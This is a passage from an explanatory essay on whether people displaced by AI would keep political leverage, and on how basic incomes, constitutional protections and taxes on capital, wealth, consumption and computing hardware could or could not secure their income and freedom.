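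They also explain how it could continue even if only the rich had any economic power. If one rich man cheats on his taxes, the other rich people's taxes pay for the courts that force him to pay. The others keep paying because the same courts would punish them if they stopped. This arrangement could support millions of people without depending on them for anything.

Pensioners are not a very good test of whether governments would provide for people whose work is not needed, because they have more political influence than people without leverage would have. They vote, many of them paid for their parents' generation, and younger people want pensions to exist when they grow old. Fear also played a part in early welfare, since one of the main aims of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck's programme was to avoid a revolution.

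People who have been severely disabled since birth are a better test. Many will never earn a wage or pay back what they receive, and they cannot threaten anyone. Rich countries support them anyway, which is good evidence that compassion and a sense of fairness can affect what governments do. But they also have relatives and friends whose taxes and work the state needs. If AI replaced nearly all labour, the state would no longer need these relatives and friends, who would lose the leverage they can now use on a disabled person's behalf.

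AI could make it much cheaper to provide for everyone. Suppose giving everyone a decent life takes 20 percent of a country's output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same standard of living would take only 2 percent. Even mildly generous owners might accept that, so the intelligence curse seems less likely to end in mass poverty in a country where some goodwill remains.

Trammell and Ho accept that an arrangement kept up by the rich alone is fragile. They compare it to robot owners all giving to charity because each would stop cooperating with any owner who did not. A shock or a new agreement among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Automated police would not stop the rich from holding one another to their promises, since that never depended on the poor. But if the rich agreed to stop paying, the poor could not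 resist.

### The power to disrupt

People can have leverage through the damage they could do, even when nobody wants their work, as the Omani rebels did. An automated economy would also have weak points. A data centre needs power lines, cables and cooling, and a crowd that blocked the road to a large one could prevent repairs. Von Knebel describes a view on which such a group has leverage if defeating it would be worse for the government than giving in, even if the group could not win.

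Automating the police and the army would weaken this reply more than any other. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government cannot treat people too badly if its soldiers come from among them, and that soldiers can refuse to obey. Machines could remove both restraints, and surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it began. Eibl and Hertog expect lasting organisations, rather than brief outbursts of anger, to change what rulers do, but an organisation that recruits members for years would also give a surveillance system more to find.

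In the example of the 80 poor and 20 rich people, this would mean a revolution could never succeed. The poor would then have to accept $10,000 a year, or nothing if AI had taken their jobs. The rich would have no reason to offer them transfers or the vote.

New weapons might also help people who want to resist. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups other than governments within about two decades. If effective drones were like bronze, and needed rare chips and huge computing power, a small elite could control them. If they were more like iron, and people could build them cheaply in a workshop, governments would have to be more careful about whom they angered, but terrorists and criminal gangs could build them too.

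### Votes and laws

Voters would also keep the formal power over the state that Christiano pointed to, because their votes count equally whether or not their work is needed. If most voters want to tax the owners of AI, they can legally do so.

Established democracies have a good record of survival. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that between 1920 and 2019, democracies that began to decline survived more often than they broke down, and it credits economic development and competition between political parties. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates from historical data that the risk of a breakdown in the United States is extremely low. But a study cited by von Knebel found that only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they had started to become more autocratic. The findings may differ partly because researchers disagree about how far a democracy must decline before it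 is counted.

All this evidence comes from a time when governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Rich democracies have been less likely to collapse than poor ones. If wealth itself protects them, the wealth from AI should make democracy more secure. But if they have been safe because their wealth came from millions of educated people, AI could make them richer and less secure. The Gulf monarchies show that a country can be rich without becoming democratic, though they had no established democracy to lose.

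Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise assumes that people who get the vote will keep it. Their *A Theory of Political Transitions* drops that assumption. In the paper's model, democracy takes money from the rich, so they may support a coup to end it, and they gain more from a coup when the country is more unequal.

In the earlier example, elections cost each rich person $32,000 a year, because the tax and the equal payment together lower a $110,000 income to $78,000. Suppose AI then raised every rich person's income to $1.1 million and left the poor with no earnings. The same tax would cost each rich person $352,000 a year. That is a similar share of income, but if staging a coup cost no more than before, the rich would have 11 times as much to gain from one.

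Today, a coup needs many officers and soldiers to take part and many others not to resist. With an automated army, it might need only the few people who could change the army's instructions. Whether votes and laws still had force would then depend on who those people were. If one president or company controlled the instructions, that president or company could end elections.

The law could also require the machines to refuse orders that a court had ruled illegal, and require the legislature and the courts to approve any change to the machines' instructions. If the machines reliably followed those instructions, which nobody can yet guarantee, they might protect elections better than human soldiers do, because a general could not persuade them to join a coup.

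It therefore matters which jobs AI takes first. If it replaced office and factory workers while people still staffed the army and police, a government that cut off transfers would have to send soldiers against their own parents and friends. Voters would still have leverage then, and could use it to decide who would control the machines that replaced the soldiers. If governments automated the army and police first, voters would have to rely on whatever rules were already in place.

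## What cash transfers change and what they leave unchanged

If voters kept control of the state, they could tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Premise 5 is that these transfers would let people consume more without restoring their leverage. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because people who accept the other four often propose a basic income as the answer.

### What a flat tax does to inequality

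Suppose a government taxes all income at a flat rate $t$ and pays the revenue back in equal amounts. If the average income is $\mu$, someone who earned $x$ ends up with

$$(1-t)x + t\mu.$$

Everyone receives the same $t\mu$, so the payment does not change the gap between any two people's incomes, but the tax shrinks every gap by the fraction $t$. The average income stays the same, so the Gini coefficient falls to $1-t$ times its old value.

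After full automation, the income Gini might be about 0.95. A 40 percent tax would lower it to 0.57, and a 60 percent tax would lower it to 0.38. A tax of about 56 percent would return it to 0.42, the current US figure for income before redistribution. These results assume that owners pay in full and that the tax does not reduce total income. Under those assumptions, redistribution could undo even an extreme concentration of income.

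The tax would not immediately change what anyone owns. Over many years, it would slow the growth of large fortunes, but ownership would still become more unequal. In the earlier example of two families living on their investments, the richer family went from having 10 times as much as the other to having 118 times as much in 50 years. If a 60 percent tax reduced both families' returns and they kept the same saving habits, the richer family would end up with about 28 times as much. The gap would be smaller if the poorer family also saved some of its basic income.

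*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which production needs both physical machines and thinking, done by people or AI. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income lowers income inequality, whether AI has automated some or all of the essential tasks, but it does not directly change how unequally people own the machines. Even a tax close to 100 percent, which would give everyone almost the same income, would leave a few people owning the machines. Grants of capital would reduce inequality in both income and ownership.

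In the model, a basic income could also shrink relative to average income without anyone cutting it. Suppose the average income is $100,000 and a 40 percent tax pays everyone $40,000. The economy then grows by 10 percent a year per person after inflation, but the government raises the payment only in line with prices. After 20 years, the average income is about $673,000, the payment is 6 percent of it, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0.57 to 0.89. People living on the payment can buy as much as before, except for things in limited supply, such as land, which richer people can now outbid them for. To prevent this, the government would have to tie the payment to income from capital. Owners would have a reason to lobby against that, because a payment that grew more slowly than their profits would take a shrinking share of them.

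The tax rate in this model is a number the economists choose. In a real country, the government has to set the rate and collect the money every year. A model of incomes cannot show whether people whose work nobody needs could make the government keep doing that.

### A kindly master and a legal right

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, object to living on someone else's goodwill because it involves *domination*. This means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere with you, even if that person treats you well. Philip Pettit, who named the opposite condition "freedom as non-domination" in 1997, gives the example of a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than an absence of interference, so this slave is not free. The master could change his mind at any moment, and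 the slave has to keep him happy.

A basic income could work like the master's kindness. Suppose an AI company pays everyone in a town $3,000 a month because its founder is fond of the place. A newspaper editor who lives on this money would hesitate to investigate the company, even if the founder had never threatened anybody.

Now suppose the law entitles the editor to the same $3,000 from the government. If an official stops her payments because of something she published, she can go to court and get them back. She still has no leverage, but as long as the courts enforce her entitlement, no official can use the payment to control her. Premise 5 can therefore be true without implying that everyone on a basic income would be dominated.

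An unconditional payment might reduce domination compared with ordinary welfare. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) explains that some republican theorists favour a UBI because welfare bureaucracies have power over claimants. For example, a caseworker may be able to stop someone's benefits over a missed appointment. If everyone gets the payment automatically, caseworkers have much less to decide.

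But a right to an income protects only the income. If a court on Ana's island could make her hand over half of the plant's output every month, the islanders would know that they could eat, but Ana could still decide what the plant made. If she owned the houses, she could also evict anyone who annoyed her. Jubb (2008) argues in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that a basic income is not enough to make people free in the labour market, even if they need one to be free.

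A legislature can also repeal the law that creates the right. If citizens control the legislature on equal terms, republicans do not regard this as domination, because the legislature's power to interfere is checked. Whether a basic income leaves people dominated therefore depends largely on premise 4, the claim that people would lose their leverage over governments.

### The power to say no

The philosophers Philippe Van Parijs and Karl Widerquist think a basic income would do more than raise people's consumption. Their argument starts from Marx's point that workers without property have to find an employer (summarised in *Debating Basic Income*, 2017). An income that did not depend on a job would let them refuse an abusive boss or leave a violent partner. Widerquist calls this "the power to say no".

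In *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, Howard and Mathur (2025) describe several ways workers could use this power. A worker could quit, cut her hours to study or care for a parent, or stay and demand better conditions. Her employer would take that demand more seriously if he knew she could afford to leave. A group of workers could use their basic incomes as a strike fund.

The wage bargain between the translator and her agency shows when this would work. She receives a basic income of $B$ whether or not she takes the job, so she compares $w + B$ if she takes it with $b + B$ if she doesn't. The $B$ cancels out, and her wage stays at $55 an hour. She would lose unemployment benefit by taking the job, so a benefit worth $10 an hour would raise her wage to $60.

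This calculation assumes an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. But a translator who can't pay next week's rent may accept the first offer, and the agency may know it. Suppose that when she is desperate, she gets only 30 percent of the gain from a deal, but she gets half when a basic income lets her wait for a better offer.

| | Gain from agreeing | Wage if she is desperate | Wage if she can hold out |
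|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $45 | $55 |
| AI could do the job, but worse | $10 | $33 | $35 |
| AI improves further | $0 | $30 | $30 |

Being able to wait is worth $10 an hour to her before AI, $2 once AI can do a worse version of the job, and nothing once the agency can do as well without her. She can still say no then, but the agency loses nothing if she does. A strike fund has the same weakness, since it lets workers stay out longer but does not make their absence cost the employer more.

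Some workers are already close to the bottom row. In *Exit strategy or exit trap?*, Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2022) point out that when jobs are scarce, many others are waiting to replace any insecure worker who threatens to leave. Routine jobs are also often the easiest to automate. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere worry that a basic income could make dismissing people more socially acceptable, because nobody would be left destitute. In earlier work, they suggested that employers might pay more to keep the staff they value most and recover the cost by treating the rest worse.

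Critics whom Howard and Mathur cite say that a basic income would have to be high enough to live on and certain to continue. Someone who relies on it to quit her job is worse off if the payments stop than if they had never started. Besides wages, many people who quit would lose things such as a pension, health insurance or the respect that comes with the work. The philosopher Orlando Lazar asks whether anyone would leave because the boss wanted the files in alphabetical order rather than by date. A basic income may protect people from the worst employers but do little about ordinary bossiness.

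The argument that a basic income gives workers the power to say no is therefore strongest before AI can replace most labour. A basic income introduced early could help them hold out for contracts that restrict how their employers use AI, but it could not give them the same bargaining power later.

### What cash did for workers

One of the largest American tests of these ideas took place in Illinois and Texas. Sam Altman called for trials of this kind in 2016 and later helped fund this one (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). The research organisation OpenResearch followed 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups. They were between 21 and 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household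 income by about 40 percent.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the other group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a participant received, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

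The payment did not lead to better jobs, although it let recipients be choosier. They applied for fewer positions, and when they were out of work, they stayed out 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions, and their results were precise enough to rule out even small gains in job quality, including a wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

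This is roughly what the bargaining model predicts for a payment that people receive in or out of work. Recipients turned down some work, but employers did not offer them better terms. The trial is an incomplete test, however. Participants knew the money would stop after three years, so they had less reason to give up a steady job. They were also a tiny part of the workforce, so employers did not need to raise wages to attract them. Employers might have to if every applicant received an extra $1,000 a month. On the other hand, employers in Illinois and Texas still needed workers, and they would no longer need them once AI could do nearly all paid work.

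Howard and Mathur more directly tested the power to say no in poor neighbourhoods of Hyderabad in India and Dhaka in Bangladesh. Many people in the Indian settlements lived by collecting rubbish or by daily wage labour. Over two years, residents received unconditional cash and support from community organisers. Howard and Mathur conclude that a basic income can strengthen workers, let them depend less on bad jobs and help them organise. These results are more encouraging than the American ones, but the organisers may have contributed to them. Howard and Mathur doubt that a basic income alone could fundamentally change relations between workers and employers.

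### Whether cash makes people more politically active

Cash could also give people more influence over their government. Richer people vote more, perhaps because they have more time and fewer worries, so a basic income might lead more poor people to take part in politics.

Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, report that $1,000 a month had no effect on political participation or engagement in the OpenResearch trial. They could rule out an effect on voting as large as the usual difference in turnout between richer and poorer people would suggest. Recipients' political preferences hardly changed either, though there was some evidence that they came to see work as more important.

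OpenResearch's *Key Findings* draws on official voting records, surveys and long interviews. Almost all recipients told interviewers that the money had not affected their political involvement. People who avoided politics, whether or not they received the larger payment, most often mentioned anger and division, disillusionment, or having no energy left for it. An extra $1,000 a month does little to reduce political anger and division or people's disillusionment.

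Geys and Sørensen's *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* used official records of Norwegian lottery wins above 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000), which were typically worth about 60 percent of a year's income. Winning shortly before an election raised the chance of voting by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, whereas comparing richer and poorer Norwegians would have suggested a rise of 9 to 13 points. Most of the difference in turnout between rich and poor therefore seems to come from something other than money.

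Cash transfers may take a generation to increase political participation. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* examines unconditional payments to American households and finds that they made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults but did not change how often their parents voted. If this holds generally, a basic income would do more for the political influence of today's children than for that of adults who lose their jobs to AI.

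None of these studies tests a universal payment from the government. Charities funded the payments in the OpenResearch trial, and OpenResearch suggests that government transfers in earlier studies may have changed people's politics because recipients credited the government. If a legislature set everyone's income, every voter would have an obvious reason to care who was elected to it.

People could also spend some of the money on politics. If ten million recipients gave $20 each, they would raise $200 million, about as much as the AI industry's donors gave for the 2026 midterms. This possibility is missing from Premise 5. If wealth can buy influence, giving money to people without wealth must give them some influence too. The owners could easily spend more if they felt threatened, and somebody would have to persuade ten million people to contribute. But a large basic income would at least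 give an opposition party a source of funding.

### Who decides what to automate

In *Beyond Redistribution*, Ava Liu accepts that a universal basic income (UBI) could reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs, but objects to how technology executives use it in debates about automation. Liu worries that the promise of a UBI could make people less politically active on the most important question, how companies use the technology. Liu belongs to the law and political economy school of legal scholarship, which studies how legal rules distribute economic power.

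Liu argues that companies choose what to automate, whereas these debates treat job losses as a natural event and leave the government to protect people from the effects. Shops installed self-checkout tills, for example, because the tills moved work from paid staff to unpaid customers, not because they did the job better. Company law, intellectual property law and employees' rights help to determine who makes such choices. A tax-funded basic income leaves those laws and rights unchanged. Workers can ask for a share of the gains, but they have no say in which technologies companies build or how they use them.

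Liu also thinks a UBI could encourage companies to automate more aggressively, knowing that the state would support the people they dismissed. In the earlier example of ten companies, each gained $17,000 by replacing a worker with AI, after losing $3,000 in sales because she had less to spend. If a basic income fully replaced her lost spending, the gain would rise to $20,000. This slightly strengthens the incentive, but the company was going to replace her anyway, and a tax on its profits to pay for the basic income would reduce the gain again.

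The political effect might be larger. People in a town where the main employer is about to lay everyone off will probably fight harder if they expect to lose their homes than if they expect $3,000 a month for life. The cash trials cannot show how much harder, because they did not involve mass layoffs. The basic income might still be the better outcome for them, but Liu argues that they would have given up their best chance to influence the decision.

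Altman proposed an American fund that would tax land and the value of companies, and would pay each person about $13,500 a year after ten years. Liu also doubts that these payments would be large enough to free anyone from needing to work.

As alternatives, Liu suggests stronger unions, industry-wide bargaining, employee ownership, and public support for technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. But Liu, like many others, doubts that AI will ever replace labour on a large scale. If it did, unions and industry-wide bargaining would lose their power. Rules about who owns technology and who decides how to use it could last longer, if workers won them while they still had leverage.

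### Alaska's dividend

A basic income can protect people from domination only if nobody can take it away at will. Alaska is the best test of this, because it has made equal payments to nearly all its residents every year since 1982. The payments come from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The state must put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the fund, which invests the money.

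State law sets the total dividend at half of 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years, divided equally among residents. This comes to slightly more than half of an average year's income. In May 2016, the legislature followed the formula and approved about $1.36 billion for that year's dividends. In June, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, reducing it to $696 million. The legislature met in July but did not vote to override him, which would have required a three-quarters majority. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

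One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The drafters of Alaska's constitution distrusted money set aside in advance because they wanted the legislature and the governor to choose between competing needs every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund, but not for income coming out of it. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

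The state cannot spend the fund's original capital without another constitutional amendment, so Alaska's constitution protects the people's collective wealth much better than their individual incomes from it.

In the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), the attorney general linked Governor Walker's cut to the state's "fiscal crisis". Walker had to act within the law, legislators could have overruled him, and a court heard the complaint. In Pettit's terms, Alaskans were not living under a master who could cut the payment on a whim. But they still lost half of it, even though nearly every voter in the state was receiving it.

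Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has kept setting smaller amounts. According to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000, plus $200 towards energy costs. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much. Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*, reports that Walker now wants to help close the state's budget gap by abolishing the dividend after a final payment of $10,000.

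When Alaska cut its dividend in 2016, every recipient lost the same amount, about $4,000 for a family of four, regardless of income. A personal income tax, which Alaska doesn't have, could have raised the same money by taking more from high earners and less from low earners, so well-off households had a reason to prefer a smaller dividend. The owners of AI would have a far stronger reason to prefer a smaller basic income, since they would pay for most of it and would hardly notice losing their own share.

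For most Alaskans, the dividend comes on top of other income. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, reports a financial adviser's suggestion to spend a third, save a third and splurge a third. A similar veto would be catastrophic for people with no wages. They would presumably fight much harder to prevent it, which might make a full basic income politically safer than a small dividend, but they would also lose much more if they failed.

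Howard and Mathur report that several sympathetic critics of basic income have suggested writing the payment itself into the constitution as a remedy, while doubting that many countries would do it. This would have protected Alaskans from Walker's veto, but it would not protect anyone from a government that ignored its courts. Such a government could also use the payments to keep people obedient.

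### Why Social Security has lasted

Defenders of transfers can point to Social Security, the American public pension programme, which has paid monthly benefits since 1940. In 2005, President George W. Bush tried to move part of it into private accounts, but the plan failed even though he had just won re-election and his party controlled both houses of Congress. The Alaskan dividend may have been vulnerable because it was small and unusual, rather than because all transfers are vulnerable.

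Social Security has lasted without giving workers an unbreakable legal right to benefits. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no contractual claim to their benefits and that Congress may change them. In 1983, Congress raised the retirement age for future pensioners and began to tax some benefits, but it has never done anything like halving everyone's payment from one year to the next.

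This is partly because Alaska's legislature has to approve the dividend every year, so the payment falls if politicians can't agree on a larger one. Social Security benefits continue automatically as long as the programme's trust funds can cover them, so anyone who wants to cut them has to win a vote in Congress. A government could make a basic income safer by setting it up like Social Security, without needing a constitutional amendment.

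The rest of the explanation is political. Pensioners vote, younger people want a pension later, and people feel they have earned Social Security because a tax on wages pays for most of it and each worker's benefits depend on past earnings. Voters who had come to rely on a basic income might defend it just as fiercely, as long as their votes still counted. But labour-replacing AI would make Social Security's link to wages hard to copy. People who had never had a job could not say they had paid for their benefits, and a tax on wages would raise very little if hardly anyone earned them.

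## Whether governments could still tax the owners

If wages shrank, the money for a basic income would have to come mostly from the owners of AI, whose power is the problem. Governments now raise far more from taxes on wages than from taxes on profits, so they would need new kinds of taxes as well as higher rates.

### Where the money comes from now

In the average OECD country in 2023, personal income tax and social security contributions provided 49 percent of tax revenue, about four times as much as taxes on company profits, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Employees' pay accounted for at least 60 percent of personal income tax revenue in 24 of the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) broke it down by source.

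The US federal government relies even more on taxing individuals. In the first ten months of fiscal year 2026, it got 87 percent of its revenue from individual income taxes and social insurance taxes, and 6.5 percent from taxes on company profits, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

Company tax receipts also fell, from $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to $452 billion in fiscal 2025, partly because a July 2025 law let companies deduct more of what they invest, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports a further fall of 24 percent in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. A company that earns $10 billion and can immediately deduct $10 billion of new equipment owes no tax on its profits that year, even if the equipment makes it far more valuable.

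Other countries have moved in the opposite direction. Across 135 countries and territories, the average share of tax revenue paid by companies rose from 12.3 percent in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023 (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026)).

Governments usually tax income from capital more lightly than wages. *The taxation of labour vs. capital income*, an OECD paper from 2023, finds this for dividends and capital gains in most of the countries it covers. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of income from capital. If the labour share falls from 60 to 13 percent, as in the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in capital, revenue falls from 24 to 17 percent of output. But output in that example grows 21-fold, so the government collects about 15 times as much money. Revenue could fall if income moved to owners without much growth. If the labour share fell to 30 percent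 while output grew by only 10 percent, revenue would drop by about 11 percent.

Higher taxes on wages could not fill the gap for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from them, as a share of output, is

$$\frac{\ell}{1+\varepsilon \ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the labour share and $\varepsilon$ measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, but only 12 percent when the labour share is 13 percent. All American taxes together now come to about 25 percent of output.

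### What each tax would do

A tax on owners can reduce what they spend without reducing what they own. The main options differ in whether they reduce ownership and in how much revenue they could raise.

| Tax on | What it could raise | What it discourages | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from capital | A lot, if capital stays in the country | Saving and investment | Slows concentration |
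| Wealth | A lot, if capital stays in the country | Saving and investment | Slows concentration, most of all if the rate rises with wealth |
| Inheritance | Little now, more if inherited fortunes grow | Saving for heirs | Slows concentration between generations |
| Consumption | A lot, if owners spend their income | Buying things instead of making them at home | Hardly any |
| Land and natural resources | Roughly 5 percent of income at most | Almost nothing | Affects only landowners and resource owners |
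| People's own use of AI | Depends on how much they spend on it | Using AI at home | Hardly any |
| Robots and computing hardware | A lot, if the machines stay in the country | Building more machines | Slows concentration |

**Capital income and wealth.** Taxing capital would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does now. Trammell and Patel explain that growth in rich countries now comes mainly from better technology, so a lower saving rate does not permanently slow it. If machines could build more machines without workers, the growth rate would depend directly on saving. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest four-fifths of their income, so the economy grows by 16 percent a year. If the government takes a quarter of that income and the people who receive it spend it all, growth falls to 12 percent. After 20 years, the economy is about 10 times its original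 size instead of 19 times.

Trammell and Patel would accept this drawback. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital because they think only redistributing capital itself would keep ownership and the power that comes with it widely spread.

A given wealth tax would take a smaller share of owners' income if returns were higher. A 2 percent annual tax takes 40 percent of the income from capital that earns 5 percent a year, but only 10 percent if the capital earns 20 percent. Rates that seem high today might therefore do little to slow the growth of large fortunes.

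An unexpected one-off tax on existing wealth does not discourage saving, because people have already done the saving. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that governments could not easily promise never to repeat it, and that many people would see it as confiscation. A one-off tax also has little lasting effect on a fast-growing fortune. An owner whose wealth grows by 8 percent a year would make up for a 5 percent tax in about eight months.

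**Inheritance.** Estate and gift taxes provided less than 1 percent of US federal revenue in the first ten months of fiscal 2026. Trammell and Patel think large inheritances are especially good to tax. They cite an estimate that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing it should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living does. But the government has to wait until the owner dies, which could take much longer if medicine improved, and the rich already use family trusts to preserve their fortunes for later generations.

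Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption once AI has replaced most labour. A steady consumption tax does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or later. Replacing all American taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Higher rates would give people more reason to evade the tax or make things themselves. The self-sufficient households in Carvalho's worst case would hardly pay it.

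A consumption tax does little to reduce the concentration of ownership. Suppose an owner with $100 billion earns $10 billion a year, spends $100 million and reinvests the rest. A 50 percent tax on consumption costs the owner $50 million, or 0.5 percent of one year's income. The owner will pay more if they ever spend the rest on consumption, but they can wait for a government that lowers the rate. In the meantime, they can use the money to buy companies and political influence without paying the tax. Trammell and Patel conclude that ownership could eventually become completely concentrated even if the government distributed the revenue from a flat consumption tax equally.

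Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing capital directly if hardly any of its income goes on human consumption, either because the owners already have everything they want to buy or because AI systems control the capital themselves. They compare the government to someone harvesting a growing tree. Suppose the world's machines are worth $100 trillion and would grow in value by 20 percent a year if left alone. A government that took 10 percent of them at the end of each year would have $12 trillion to share out in the first year, and the value of the remaining machines would grow by 8 percent a year. A government that took 4 percent would start with only $4.8 trillion, but the value would grow by 15 percent a year, and after about 14 years people would receive more each year than under the higher tax.

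In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. The best tax rate rises to about 11 percent under an assumption about people's preferences that Korinek and Lockwood say fits the evidence better.

**Land and other rents.** Economists use *rent* to mean income above what it takes to get someone to invest or supply a resource. A tax on rent discourages neither, and landlords cannot avoid it by moving their land abroad. But natural resources bring in only a small part of world income, which limits what taxing them could raise. A tax on urban land could raise more, as long as businesses still needed to be near people.

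AI companies with little competition might also earn large rents, but these are hard to identify. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth becomes worth $12 billion. The investors have gained only 20 percent overall, even though the $11 billion profit on the tenth looks like a windfall. If the government took half of that profit and gave no relief for the failures, the 20 percent gain would become a 35 percent loss, and few people would invest in the next ten start-ups.

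Some proposals would tax the tokens that AI models produce. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax should fall on people's own use of AI and exempt businesses. A hospital that paid a tax on every AI diagnosis might go back to slower methods. A tax on a family's AI tutor would be an ordinary consumption tax, though families could avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

Taxing robots and computing hardware would discourage companies from building more of them. While people still have jobs, that could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers, but this benefit would disappear once human work had lost most of its value. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* gives a reason to focus on hardware in the long run. Software is easy to copy, so machines and computing power would become the scarce part of production, and their owners would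 gradually receive nearly all income.

### Moving capital abroad

Owners can avoid a tax by investing somewhere else. They cannot easily move a data centre, but they can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel use an example to show why this would happen much faster in an automated economy.

Suppose an investor has $100 billion of capital in each of two countries. One country raises its tax on capital, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. At a 5 percent return, the investor earns $10 billion in the first year, which brings the low-tax country to $110 billion while the high-tax country stays at $100 billion. The low-tax country takes most of a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. At a 100 percent return, the investor earns $200 billion in the first year, which brings the low-tax country to $300 billion by the end of that year.

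The example assumes that machines last. If they lose 30 percent of their value each year, as Trammell and Patel report for AI chips, the investor can also move capital by not replacing old machines in the high-tax country. Even at a return of 5 percent after that loss, the high-tax country would have $70 billion left after one year and the low-tax country would have $140 billion.

Robot factories could also locate in more places, because they would not need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel mention international waters and outer space. Electricity, building permits and security would still limit the choice, so a government with plenty of electricity and a stable legal system could probably tax them more than one without.

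Countries could prevent much of this by agreeing on a common tax. They have had some success against tax havens. In 2010, the United States passed a law threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its long tradition of banking secrecy. But tax havens have small economies, partly because they have few workers. If growth depended only on capital, a country that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might threaten them instead.

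In countries without AI companies, most of the income the government would like to tax goes to foreigners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that this affects inequality within such a country in the same way as if the AI kept the income for itself. The government could still tax AI services that its residents buy, because those customers would remain in the country even if the company moved its computers.

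### Why taxing the rich might become easier

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in other ways, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now worry that surgeons and entrepreneurs will work less if they are taxed too heavily. If AI performed the operations and ran the companies, there would be no human effort to discourage. Taxes would still slow growth by reducing saving.

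If output grew enormously, even a small tax could also raise a lot of money, so owners might not think it was worth fighting. They would be less likely to fight a tax meant to end poverty than one meant to stop ownership from becoming concentrated, which would have to be much heavier.

People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. But they do not always vote to tax it. In November 2025, 78 percent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

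The history of taxation is fairly encouraging, although past governments needed workers and soldiers, and governments in an AI economy may not. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments responded to earlier economic changes with new taxes, including modern income taxes in the early twentieth century and value added taxes in the second half of the century.

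### Recent attempts

California held the biggest American test of a wealth tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. The health workers' union behind it estimated it would raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, as Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*.

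If the union's estimate was right, opponents spent about 38 cents for every $100 of tax they would otherwise have paid. They outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, but money may not have decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the measure, arguing that a one-off tax would not solve California's budget problems. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that opponents also warned that billionaires would leave and California would lose their future income tax payments.

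Billionaires also put their own measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot, and it narrowly passed (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. State lawmakers cannot override the ban, so the union would need voters to undo it if the union proposes a billionaire tax again in 2028, as it plans to.

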